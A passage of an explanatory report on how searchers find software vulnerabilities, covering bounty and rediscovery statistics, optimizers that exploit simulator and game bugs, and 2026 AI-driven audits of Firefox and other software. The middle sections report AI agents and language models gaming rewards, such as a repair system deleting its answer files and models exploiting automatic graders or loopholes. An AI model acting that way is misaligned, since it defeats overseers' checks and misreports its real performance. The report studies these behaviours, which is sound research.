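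This problem affects Maillart and colleagues' figures on time less. After a bounty program's launch, its rate of finds fell on average as *t*^(−0.4), which gives about 40% as many finds in the tenth week as in the first, and about 16% as many in the hundredth. Böhme and Falk's law implies a decline of 1/*t* for fuzzing unchanging software, which would give 10% and 1%. The slower decline may mean that people keep finding new angles, but Maillart and colleagues suggest it may also reflect when people had time to search. Individual programs also varied, with Twitter's finds coming in at an almost constant rate and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaking months after launch.

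### Insiders, outsiders and attackers

Comparing what different searchers found in the same program is a more direct test of whether they find different vulnerabilities. Atefi and colleagues did this with 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. They separated reports by the browsers' own teams from those by outsiders, who submitted nearly half of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

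The two groups' reports differed significantly in all five respects that Atefi and colleagues tested: type of flaw, part of the browser, severity, programming language, and whether the flaw had reached the public version. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that keeps using memory after releasing it. In Firefox, outsiders concentrated on the code that represents web pages, and insiders on the part of the JavaScript engine that translates scripts into machine code.

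This difference doesn't prove that either group was unable to find the other's vulnerabilities. Insiders and outsiders have different incentives, and insiders spend more of their effort on versions not yet released to the public. The insiders' reports also include those from automated tools such as ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system for Chrome, so the comparison is partly between fuzzers and people. Whatever the reasons for the difference, outsiders report a different mix of vulnerabilities, which helps a company learn what its own search misses.

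Attackers seem to differ from both groups, although the evidence is limited. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 vulnerabilities in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. All of the Chromium ones affected the public version, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited XPConnect, a component that rarely appeared in outsiders' reports. With samples this small, a few attacks by one group of attackers could produce such a pattern.

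### How often two searchers find the same vulnerability

Rediscovery, when a second searcher independently finds the same vulnerability, measures more precisely how much searches overlap. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, calculated it from the records of four open-source projects. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. They included only serious vulnerabilities, except in the encryption library OpenSSL, where they also included those of medium severity.

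| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Rediscoveries usually came soon after the first discovery. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries made within a year happened in the first month. For Chrome, only 10 of the 195 rediscoveries came after more than six months.

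*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reported a much lower figure in the same year. Ablon and Bogart, of the US research institute RAND, had access to a private group's collection of over 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no public fix. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile. According to Herr and colleagues, the figure within 90 days was below 1%.

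The average exploit in RAND's collection lasted 6.9 years, but about a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. The Intercept (2017) reports that some of these stopped working because a software upgrade had made them obsolete. An exploit can therefore stop working without anyone rediscovering the vulnerability, which may help explain why a quarter were so short-lived when the rediscovery rate was 5.7% a year.

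The two studies measure different things. Herr and colleagues look for any two parties who reported the same flaw to its developer, while Ablon and Bogart look for outsiders who found a flaw that one particular group already had. A flaw has many more chances to be counted as a duplicate when any pair of searchers qualifies. The flaws also differ, since the group RAND studied had selected vulnerabilities it could turn into working exploits, most of them in closed-source software, predominantly Microsoft's. A stockpile tends to accumulate vulnerabilities that are hard to find, because the easy ones leave it once somebody else reports them. RAND's sample is also small, with accurate dates for only 127 exploits.

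The length of time also matters, because at a steady 5.7% a year, outsiders would find about a third of a stockpile within seven years. Herr and colleagues can't follow a vulnerability for that long, since a second finder has little reason to report a flaw once the developer publishes a fix. Their count therefore covers only the time between the first report and the fix, which may be as short as seven days for some open-source projects.

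Neither study can count people who find a vulnerability and keep it secret, as an attacker would. Both rates therefore probably underestimate how often anyone finds the same flaw.

Record-keeping also affects the measured rate of rediscovery. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm independently found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so Heartbleed isn't one of the two OpenSSL cases in the table. Records can also make the rate too high. Herr and colleagues' original rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher, partly because Chrome's records marked a bug as a duplicate when ClusterFuzz had reported it twice.

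Publicity can make searches overlap more. In 2015 researchers announced a flaw in Stagefright, Android's code for handling media files, that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a message. Several of the Android duplicates are related flaws in the same code. People who search the same code because they have just read about it are not fully independent of one another, and this may have contributed to Android's high rate of duplicates.

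Rewards probably have a similar effect. Atefi and colleagues found that people rediscovered critical vulnerabilities more often than most other vulnerabilities in both browsers, and they suggest that higher payments partly explain this. But in the data Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, gave Herr and colleagues, the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe vulnerabilities and over 25% for the next two levels. Severe flaws may be harder to find but attract more searchers, so the balance between these two effects could differ between programs.

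### What the overlap implies about the vulnerabilities nobody has found

The value of fixing a vulnerability depends on whether an attacker would have found it. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) argued that a flaw known only to a well-meaning researcher who stays silent harms nobody. It becomes dangerous if attackers find it themselves or learn of it from an announcement. If attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, publishing a fix gains defenders little, and the announcement may help attackers target people who haven't installed it. Thor Lancelot Simon objected in discussion that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that how often people rediscover the same flaws was an open question that had not been studied enough.

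The later figures weaken his argument without refuting it. With a rediscovery rate of 10% or 20%, some fixes do remove flaws that others would have found. Herr and colleagues calculate that another party would have found 63 of the 287 serious Android vulnerabilities recorded in 2016 at their rate of 21.9%, compared with 17 at a rate of 6%. But for most vulnerabilities in these records, there is no sign that anyone else found them before the fix.

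The overlap can also be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain. Suppose two researchers independently search the same program and each finds 100 vulnerabilities. If 50 are the same, the second researcher has found half of what the first one found, which suggests that each has found about half of all the vulnerabilities and that the total is around 200. If only five are the same, each has apparently found a twentieth, and the total is around 2,000. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in a second.

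This calculation assumes that all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find and that both researchers search at random. If some are much easier, both researchers find those, and the estimate is too low. In the earlier eight-bug example, two separate fuzzers that make 10,000 attempts each will find 2.7 bugs on average, and about 2.4 of those will be the same. The formula then gives a total of about three bugs instead of eight.

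Differences in skill cause the opposite error. If one researcher looks only at networking code and the other only at graphics, they will find none of the same vulnerabilities, even if the program has just 200. A low overlap can therefore mean that many vulnerabilities remain or that the searchers have different skills. Atefi and colleagues' comparison of insiders and outsiders suggests that at least part of the low overlap comes from such differences. The published rates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they give the chance that any of hundreds of other searchers reported the same flaw in time, and the formula needs the overlap between two people.

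The timing of rediscoveries is more useful than their overall rate in the dispute over whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Atefi and colleagues estimated the chance that someone rediscovers a still-unfixed vulnerability on a given day after its first report. This chance fell quickly in the first few days and stayed low long afterward. They conclude that a limited pool of vulnerabilities is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

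Their comparison of public and development versions supports the same conclusion. The weekly rediscovery rate for unfixed vulnerabilities was lower in the public versions of both browsers, although more outsiders were reporting flaws there. Many of the easily found vulnerabilities are apparently fixed before release. Herr and colleagues also mention a simulation by HackerOne and academic researchers that gave a rediscovery rate of 9% for immature software and less than 1% for hardened software, but the simulation's developers had not published their method.

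Vulnerabilities are probably sparse in the places where most searchers look, but their density in places that are harder to search is unknown. Fixing the ones that are easy to find protects well against an attacker who searches much as the defender does, but less well against one with different skills, even if that attacker makes no more attempts.

### Whether old code runs dry

If vulnerabilities are sparse, unchanged code should eventually have few left. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested this on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. At the end of the study, 61% of the lines of code dated from before the first version examined and had not changed since. Of the vulnerabilities reported during the study, 62% were already in that first version.

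Old code supplied about as many vulnerabilities as its share of the system would suggest, though people had had more time to search it than the newer code. Ozment and Schechter nevertheless found strong statistical evidence of a decrease. In his dissertation, Ozment also found evidence that people were detecting vulnerabilities in OpenBSD at a falling rate.

Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code added or changed in each version, or about one per 30,000 lines. This includes only vulnerabilities that somebody had found by then, and Ozment and Schechter point out that the densities will rise as people report more.

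Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable over time, but today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. The improvement seems to come largely from people finding and fixing old flaws, and new code can undo some of it.

Other software doesn't always follow this pattern. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine XRDS, describes an analysis of many projects that found no significant rise or fall in security bugs overall. In individual projects, the number could rise or fall sharply from version to version.

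A falling count can also mean that fewer people are working on the problem. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related server program. They reasoned that fixes should become less frequent if vulnerabilities were running out. But for Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. Without a record of effort, we can't tell whether a count fell because fewer people were looking or because there was less left to find.

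Even when the vulnerabilities that one kind of search can find really have become rarer, a different kind may still find many. Shi and colleagues' Firefox data end in 2020, after years of fuzzing, paid reports and internal review had made the browser measurably less vulnerable. Work with an AI model later led Mozilla to fix 271 security bugs in the same browser.

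## Emulators and simulators: optimizers that found holes nobody asked for

Engineers build fuzzers to find flaws, and companies pay bounty hunters to do the same. But optimizers with different goals, such as a high score in a video game, also find flaws in the software around them. Many known cases come from games and physics simulations, where researchers can train AI agents cheaply and watch what they do.

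### Game bugs, inaccuracies and escapes

An emulator is a program that imitates one machine on another, so that a modern PC can run games written for an old console. The game works with an imitated processor and memory, and should have no access to the PC itself. This makes the emulator a sandbox, even if its developers only wanted to play old games. Stories about "breaking" an emulated game may refer to three very different things: a bug in the game, an inaccuracy in the emulator, or an escape to the host computer.

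Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, often exploit bugs. In a tool-assisted speedrun, they use an emulator to work out controller inputs frame by frame, going back to a saved state whenever an attempt fails. In Super Mario World, such inputs can trigger a bug that makes the console run stored data as code. The players control some of that data through their button presses, so they can run code of their own. In 2014 a team fed prepared inputs into a real console and turned the game into versions of Pong and Snake. The bug is in the game, so exploiting it doesn't require an emulator. When the game does run in an emulator, the bug gives control of only the emulated console.

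An emulator is inaccurate where it behaves differently from the machine it imitates. ZSNES, a once-popular emulator of the Super Nintendo console, was not very accurate. Some fans who translated or modified games designed their versions around its quirks, and many of these versions don't run properly on the real console. They rely on the emulator's inaccuracies but don't gain access to anything outside it.

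In *ZSNES exploit*, a 2015 post on a speedrunning forum, Amaraticando reported that a specially made game file could escape the ZSNES emulator and run its own code on the host PC. The post quotes a statement that three such bugs had turned up and that it was "likely that more remain". Of the three examples, only this one involves a sandbox vulnerability.

An attacker could also combine a game bug with an emulator escape. If button presses can make a game run any code, and that code can escape from the emulator, a list of button presses could in principle take over a PC.

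Emulators also run in places where few users expect them. Gold (2016), in *Super Mari-owned*, reports that security researcher Chris Evans found a way to run code on a Linux desktop through a Nintendo music file. The desktop's media software emulated the console's processor to play such files. SecurityWeek describes a similar exploit by Evans that used flaws in an emulated Sony sound processor. Ormandy (2015), in *Do we understand the risk vs. benefit trade-offs of security software?*, notes that many antivirus products briefly run suspicious programs in an emulator. An attacker can get a file into that emulator through an email or a web page, so any vulnerability in it is easy to reach.

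People who were looking for holes found these escapes. The optimizers described below mostly found the equivalent of game bugs and inaccuracies.

### Flaws in simulated physics

A simulator imitates a process, such as a robot walking. To save computing time, it takes shortcuts that work well for ordinary movements but may fail for unusual ones. An optimizer will keep an unusual movement that scores well, even if it would not work in reality. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms.

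Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that were supposed to swim. His simulator made larger errors during fast movements, and some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In Nick Cheney's work on soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced small bodies that sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them out with enough force to move them along.

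In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. Some candidates produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the landing was scored as perfectly gentle.

Such exploits work only in the simulation, just as some game versions run only on ZSNES. The same can happen when the simulator is a trained neural network. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that kept the imitated monsters from shooting, but these don't work in the real game.

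A few cases are closer to a sandbox vulnerability. In one experiment, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the comparison then gave every candidate a perfect score. This is a real counterpart to the earlier example of the sorting program that overwrote its own timing record. In both cases, the candidates could access files that should have been off limits.

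In another experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal. The algorithm produced a radio receiver that picked up waves from nearby computers and amplified them. The experimenters had not shielded the circuit from outside signals, so the algorithm could use them.

Finding such flaws does not always take a powerful search. Feldt expected his problem to need many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, because overflowing a number was far easier than braking well. Fixing one flaw may just lead the optimizer to another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, and the next results broke a different physical law.

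### How researchers selected these stories

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and turned them into what they call a "greatest hits" collection of 32. Dharna and colleagues' sequel, also curated, contains 26 anecdotes about other kinds of AI. Researchers remember and submit such stories because the outcome surprised them, so they have no reason to report a run in which an optimizer learned to walk normally or learned nothing. The collections show that exploits occur in many kinds of software, but not how often, because nobody has counted the searches that found none.

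Other exploits go unreported. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers often treat them as obstacles, fix the bug and continue the experiment. An exploit that raises the score slightly without looking strange may go unnoticed. The true share of searches that find an exploit could therefore be lower or higher than the stories suggest.

A bigger problem for the claim that stronger search finds more flaws is that most of the anecdotes describe a single search. Sims's creatures exploited his simulator, but we don't know whether half as many generations would have been enough, or whether ten times as many would have uncovered further flaws. These cases show that search can find flaws, but to learn whether stronger search finds more of them, we need to compare searches of different power in the same environment.

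### A bug in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, allow a small comparison of this kind. They tested a simple evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s, on eight Atari games. It worked as follows:

1. The algorithm starts with a neural network that looks at the screen and chooses a joystick move. The network has about 1.7 million adjustable numbers.
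2. It makes 798 copies, changes the numbers in each copy slightly at random, and lets each copy play one game.
3. It averages the 50 copies with the highest scores, giving more weight to the better ones, and starts the next round from the result.

Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made three runs per game, and another three with a more specialized evolution strategy from OpenAI. They also saved each network after two hours, or sooner if it had trained on a billion frames. The table gives the results for Q*bert, in which the player jumps between platforms to complete levels. Each figure is a network's average score over 30 games, and the three runs are listed in order of score.

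| Algorithm | Early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evolution strategy | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

The score of 263,242 comes from a bug. After completing the first level, the agent jumps around seemingly at random. The game fails to move on to the second level, the platforms start to blink, and the agent gains close to a million points. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000. They add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

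The algorithm also found a way to repeatedly lure an enemy off the platforms. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to another bug, in which the game doesn't count the agent's own fall as a lost life. But according to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent does lose a life and earns enough points to win it back, which would make this a strategy within the rules.

No network was exploiting the million-point bug early in training, so finding it took additional search. There is only weak evidence that the simple algorithm is better at finding it. If each run of either algorithm had a one in three chance of finding the bug, three runs of OpenAI's would still all miss it about 30% of the time. The successful network was also unreliable, with a low score in 22 of its 30 test games.

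Unlike the anecdotes, this study also reports its unsuccessful searches. The main comparison covers 48 training runs across the eight games, and only one run ended with a score that high.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to teach two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and seekers scored when they could see a hider.

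After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After about 100 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. About 10 million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the playing area and locking them in place. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage.

But after 380 million games, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building a shelter.

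Here a longer search in an unchanged simulator clearly found an exploit that a shorter one had missed. But the delay reflects the seekers' incentives as well as the difficulty of discovering box surfing. They had little reason to surf while they could still move the ramps, and the exploit became valuable once the hiders had closed off that easier route.

The agents' progress also depended on how much experience they learned from at each update. In a separate test, agents with the standard amount needed 132 million games to reach the stage of locking ramps. Those with a quarter or an eighth of that amount never reached it, so they would not have encountered the situation in which surfing is useful.

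The agents exploited other flaws too. Dharna and colleagues recount that the playing area originally had no boundary, so the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving. Hiders later learned to push ramps through the corner of those walls, where seekers couldn't get them. Baker and colleagues nevertheless think further training will probably not take agents beyond the six stages of strategy already seen, because the environment is so simple.

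### Agents of different sizes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately varied the power of the search. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood sugar control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They used nine scoring rules that each differed somewhat from the intended goal, and their largest neural networks were 100 to 10,000 times the size of their smallest.

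In one traffic simulation, agents controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys on average but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Those cars never arrived, but the average speed stayed high because the many cars already on the highway kept moving fast.

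For five of the nine scoring rules, larger networks did worse on the intended goal, and for four of these the drop came suddenly at a certain size. Tests on small agents may therefore not predict how larger ones will behave. For the other four rules, larger networks did no worse, but under one of them, in Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered performance on the intended goal. Finer control over the cars had a similar effect in the traffic simulation.

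However, the flaws in this experiment were mostly in the scoring rules. A car that stops on a ramp, for example, does nothing the simulator was supposed to prevent. Pan and colleagues mention one real simulator bug, which let some Riverraid agents survive by halting their plane at the start of a level, but they don't relate it to the agents' size. Their results show that more capable agents exploit flawed goals more, which is only indirect evidence about holes in simulators.

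### Experiments with language models and other recent agents

Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models. One, reported in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), comes close to a discovery curve for exploits. The researchers trained models to score well in simulated environments, including ones about pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, while adding new rules to close the loopholes the models found. In five of the environments, they extended training from 10 rounds to 100. Scores peaked early in most of these, but the number of loopholes found kept growing to the end.

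The count may be higher than the number of separate flaws, because many of the new rules blocked only the wording of a loophole, and the models found versions that worked the same way.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the difficulty of a single loophole. A model with seven billion parameters trained on math problems that came with a hint it could exploit. It learned to use a plain hint within a few training steps, and needed progressively more steps when the hint took one, two or three stages to work out. It eventually reached nearly the maximum score in every version, so more training made up for greater difficulty, at least over this range.

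For other flaws, repeating the same search achieves little. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) tested agents that tried to score against the computer-controlled goalie in the hockey game NHL26. Repeated runs of ordinary reinforcement learning produced 20 results but only two distinct strategies. A method that looked for different solutions found both and eight more. In terms of the discovery curve, the new method raised the probability of finding strategies that the old one rarely reached. Playtesters still had to judge which of the ten were unwanted exploits rather than good hockey.

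The evidence on model strength is mixed. In a coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models began to exploit the automatic grader only above a certain size, similar to the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues observed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more exploitation, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls it only suggestive.

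*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents. It measured how much better they did on tests they could see than on hidden tests of the same program. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero, probably because a stronger model can often write a program that works, so it has less need to fit its code to the visible tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested five models in text-based games with built-in loopholes, and most used the loopholes more often as the games became harder.

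These rates depend on both a model's ability to find flaws and its reasons for using them. A stronger model may exploit fewer flaws in easy tasks but still be able to find more of them when a task is too hard to solve as intended. Language models have also taken unintended routes in escape tests. To measure the ability alone, testers have to ask a model to look for flaws.

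## AI audits of real software: a stronger searcher on code already searched

In 2026 several software companies used AI models to look for vulnerabilities in programs that people and fuzzers had already searched for years. Firefox comes closest to a natural experiment because human researchers, fuzzers, one AI model and then a stronger one searched largely the same code. Each searcher could find only what the earlier ones had left.

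### Firefox up to April 2026

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early experiments that used models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws in high-risk Firefox code. The models produced too many false positives for the method to be practical on a larger scale.

In early 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, worked with Mozilla to scan the browser with Claude Opus 4.6. This led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. It works roughly as follows:

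1. Engineers choose files or functions to search, partly by judgment and partly from automated signals.
2. The system starts many temporary virtual machines. In each one, a model receives a single target file and the instruction to find a bug there and build a test that triggers it.
3. The model reads the code, guesses at a flaw, writes a test and runs it. It can discard a guess that it cannot reproduce.
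4. The system compares the findings with known bugs and removes duplicates.
5. Engineers assess what remains, then write, review and test the fixes.

The first searches with this system used Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes, and they found many unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla then switched to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

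Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The table divides the April total by source. The figures for three of the groups are approximate because Mozilla reports each as about a third of 111 bugs.

| How the bugs fixed in April came to light | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
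| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview accounts for almost three quarters of the total. But outside reports alone exceeded the number of security bugs Mozilla used to fix in a month, and so did the bugs found by fuzzing and other older methods. Mozilla had noticed a sharp increase in outside reports over the preceding months. Some of those outsiders were probably using AI too, but the older methods were clearly still finding bugs.

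Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. In the sample of reports Mozilla published, one bug was 15 years old and another was 20. A third bug involved tables with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years. A fourth was in code that both Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively.

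Several of the published bugs are vulnerabilities in the browser's sandbox. The search for these assumes that an attacker already controls the sandboxed process that displays a website. The model may change Firefox's code to imitate such an attacker, as long as the changed code runs only in that process.

One of these holes let the sandboxed process send any image to the privileged process for decoding. An attacker could combine this with a flaw in the image decoder to escape the sandbox. The hole causes no crash, so a searcher can find it only by working out which inputs the privileged process should trust.

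Human researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by altering certain basic JavaScript objects in the privileged process, so Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. Mozilla found in its logs that the models tried this kind of escape many times and that the change stopped them.

### Explaining the jump from 22 to 271

The second figure is about twelve times the first, but the model was only one of several things that changed. Mozilla attributes the increase to both more capable models and much better techniques for directing them. The 22 bugs came from its first collaboration with Anthropic, before Mozilla had its own system. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla had already tuned the instructions, learned to run many searches in parallel and set up a process for handling the results.

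The two searches probably also differed in effort. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and Mozilla's accounts don't give the number of attempts or the computing time for either model. A fairer test would run both models in the same system, on the same version of Firefox and with the same budget. The April figures come from a single system, but they don't provide this test because we don't know how much searching the other models did to find their 37 or so bugs.

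The count also depends on what Mozilla calls a vulnerability. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the official advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries. Each entry has a CVE identifier, the standard public label for a disclosed vulnerability, but Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff under a few shared identifiers. Three of these groups in Firefox 150 contain 316 bugs, including some that Mozilla found by other means.

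Mozilla also generally doesn't build exploits to check whether an attacker could use a bug. It gives a high rating to bugs with certain symptoms, such as a program using memory after releasing it, and assumes that someone could exploit them with enough effort. A count of flaws with working exploits would probably be much lower than 271.

Access to source code matters less in this comparison, because Firefox is open source and human researchers could read it too. But that access limits what the result implies about other sandboxes, because an AI system inside a sandbox might not have the sandbox's source code, a special build of the software or permission to rewrite one side of the boundary.

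Even with these qualifications, AI models clearly found, within a few months, several hundred security bugs that earlier searches had missed. It is much less certain how many of them Opus 4.6 would have found with the same system and more time.

### The months after April

If the spring search had removed most of the vulnerabilities such models can find, later searches should have found fewer. In May, Mozilla wrote that Firefox still had hidden bugs left to find. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) reports "hundreds" of vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview but gives no monthly breakdown, so it doesn't show whether the counts fell.

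Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 151, which came out on May 19, lists 31 entries, ten fewer than the advisory for Firefox 150. This doesn't show that the number of bugs fell, because three of the 31 entries each cover an unstated number of internally found bugs, and almost all the bugs in Firefox 150 were in grouped entries like these.

The other 28 entries are more informative, because Mozilla lists outside reports individually. Four of them describe sandbox escapes, even though Mozilla had just used AI models to search for this type of flaw. Mozilla's July advisory lists at least two more from individual researchers, and its August advisory adds another. Some of these researchers may have used AI, and some may have reported their bugs before Mozilla's search ended. Still, the search evidently missed sandbox escapes that others could find.

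TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gives 167 security fixes for a release in late October, far fewer than the 423 in April. But Mozilla had released new versions every four or five weeks until August, and then released the five versions from 155 to 159 in about ten weeks. If other releases at the time had similar numbers of fixes, the monthly total would have been above 300. TecStudio may also be counting something different from what Mozilla's monthly chart shows.

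TecStudio credits the 167 discoveries to AI from OpenAI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) attributes only 81 to one OpenAI model, so the company's tools may not have found all 167. Even 81 would be a substantial addition, since Mythos Preview had recently searched the browser, though some could be in code that Mozilla added after that search.

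The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that security fixes take up 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. The monthly number of fixes has probably fallen from its April peak, but it still seems to be several times as high as in 2025.

### Chrome, the Linux kernel, curl and Project Glasswing

Like Firefox, Google's Chrome had already been through years of fuzzing and bounty searches. It still fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June, according to 何.

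The Linux kernel matters particularly for sandboxes because containers rely on it to keep programs apart. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), from NIST and two universities, found that severe kernel bugs at least ten years old were surfacing several times as often in the second half of 2026 as in 2025. Their survey of AI vulnerability research, *SoK*, has not yet been peer reviewed.

OpenAI's kernel results concern known vulnerabilities rather than new ones. According to EconoTimes, the company claims that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and produced 948 working exploits that gain extra privileges. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one. But the result suggests that many kernel bugs can be exploited in practice, which Mozilla's method of rating bugs can't show.

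The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, has had a more mixed experience. In 2025, people sent him so many worthless AI-written reports that only about 5% of the reports curl received were valid, according to Lbath and colleagues. In 2026 he described a large volume of good reports, but most of the vulnerabilities were of low or medium severity. Curl is much smaller than a browser, so it has less code that could contain serious flaws.

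Anthropic used Mythos Preview on a much wider range of software. Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, a group of large technology companies that Anthropic gave early access to the model for defensive work. Mozilla was not a member and got the model through its existing relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human help. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms assessed 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6%.

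Many of the reported vulnerabilities remained unfixed. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent outside maintainers 1,871 reports that a security firm had first reviewed, and the maintainers had fixed 464, or about 25%. Of another 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly, they had fixed 165, or about 5%. Many of the reports may have been too recent for a fix. But syzbot, which automatically fuzzes the Linux kernel, had a similar problem before language models were involved. Between 2019 and 2023, developers fixed only 26% of its reports within 90 days.

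### Disclosures across all software

Lbath and colleagues analyzed more than 300,000 CVE records to see whether this was happening more widely. Organizations published 89,749 of the records between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number almost quadrupled in 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

It isn't clear how much of this increase is due to AI. Only 2,290 records from 2026 name an AI system as the finder, which is less than 5% of the increase even if none of them would have been filed without AI. Most records don't name any tool, so AI's contribution could be far larger. Some of the increase may come from changes in record-keeping. Mozilla notes that some browser makers don't assign CVE identifiers to bugs they find themselves. If one of these companies started assigning them, its count would jump without any change in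 how well it searches.

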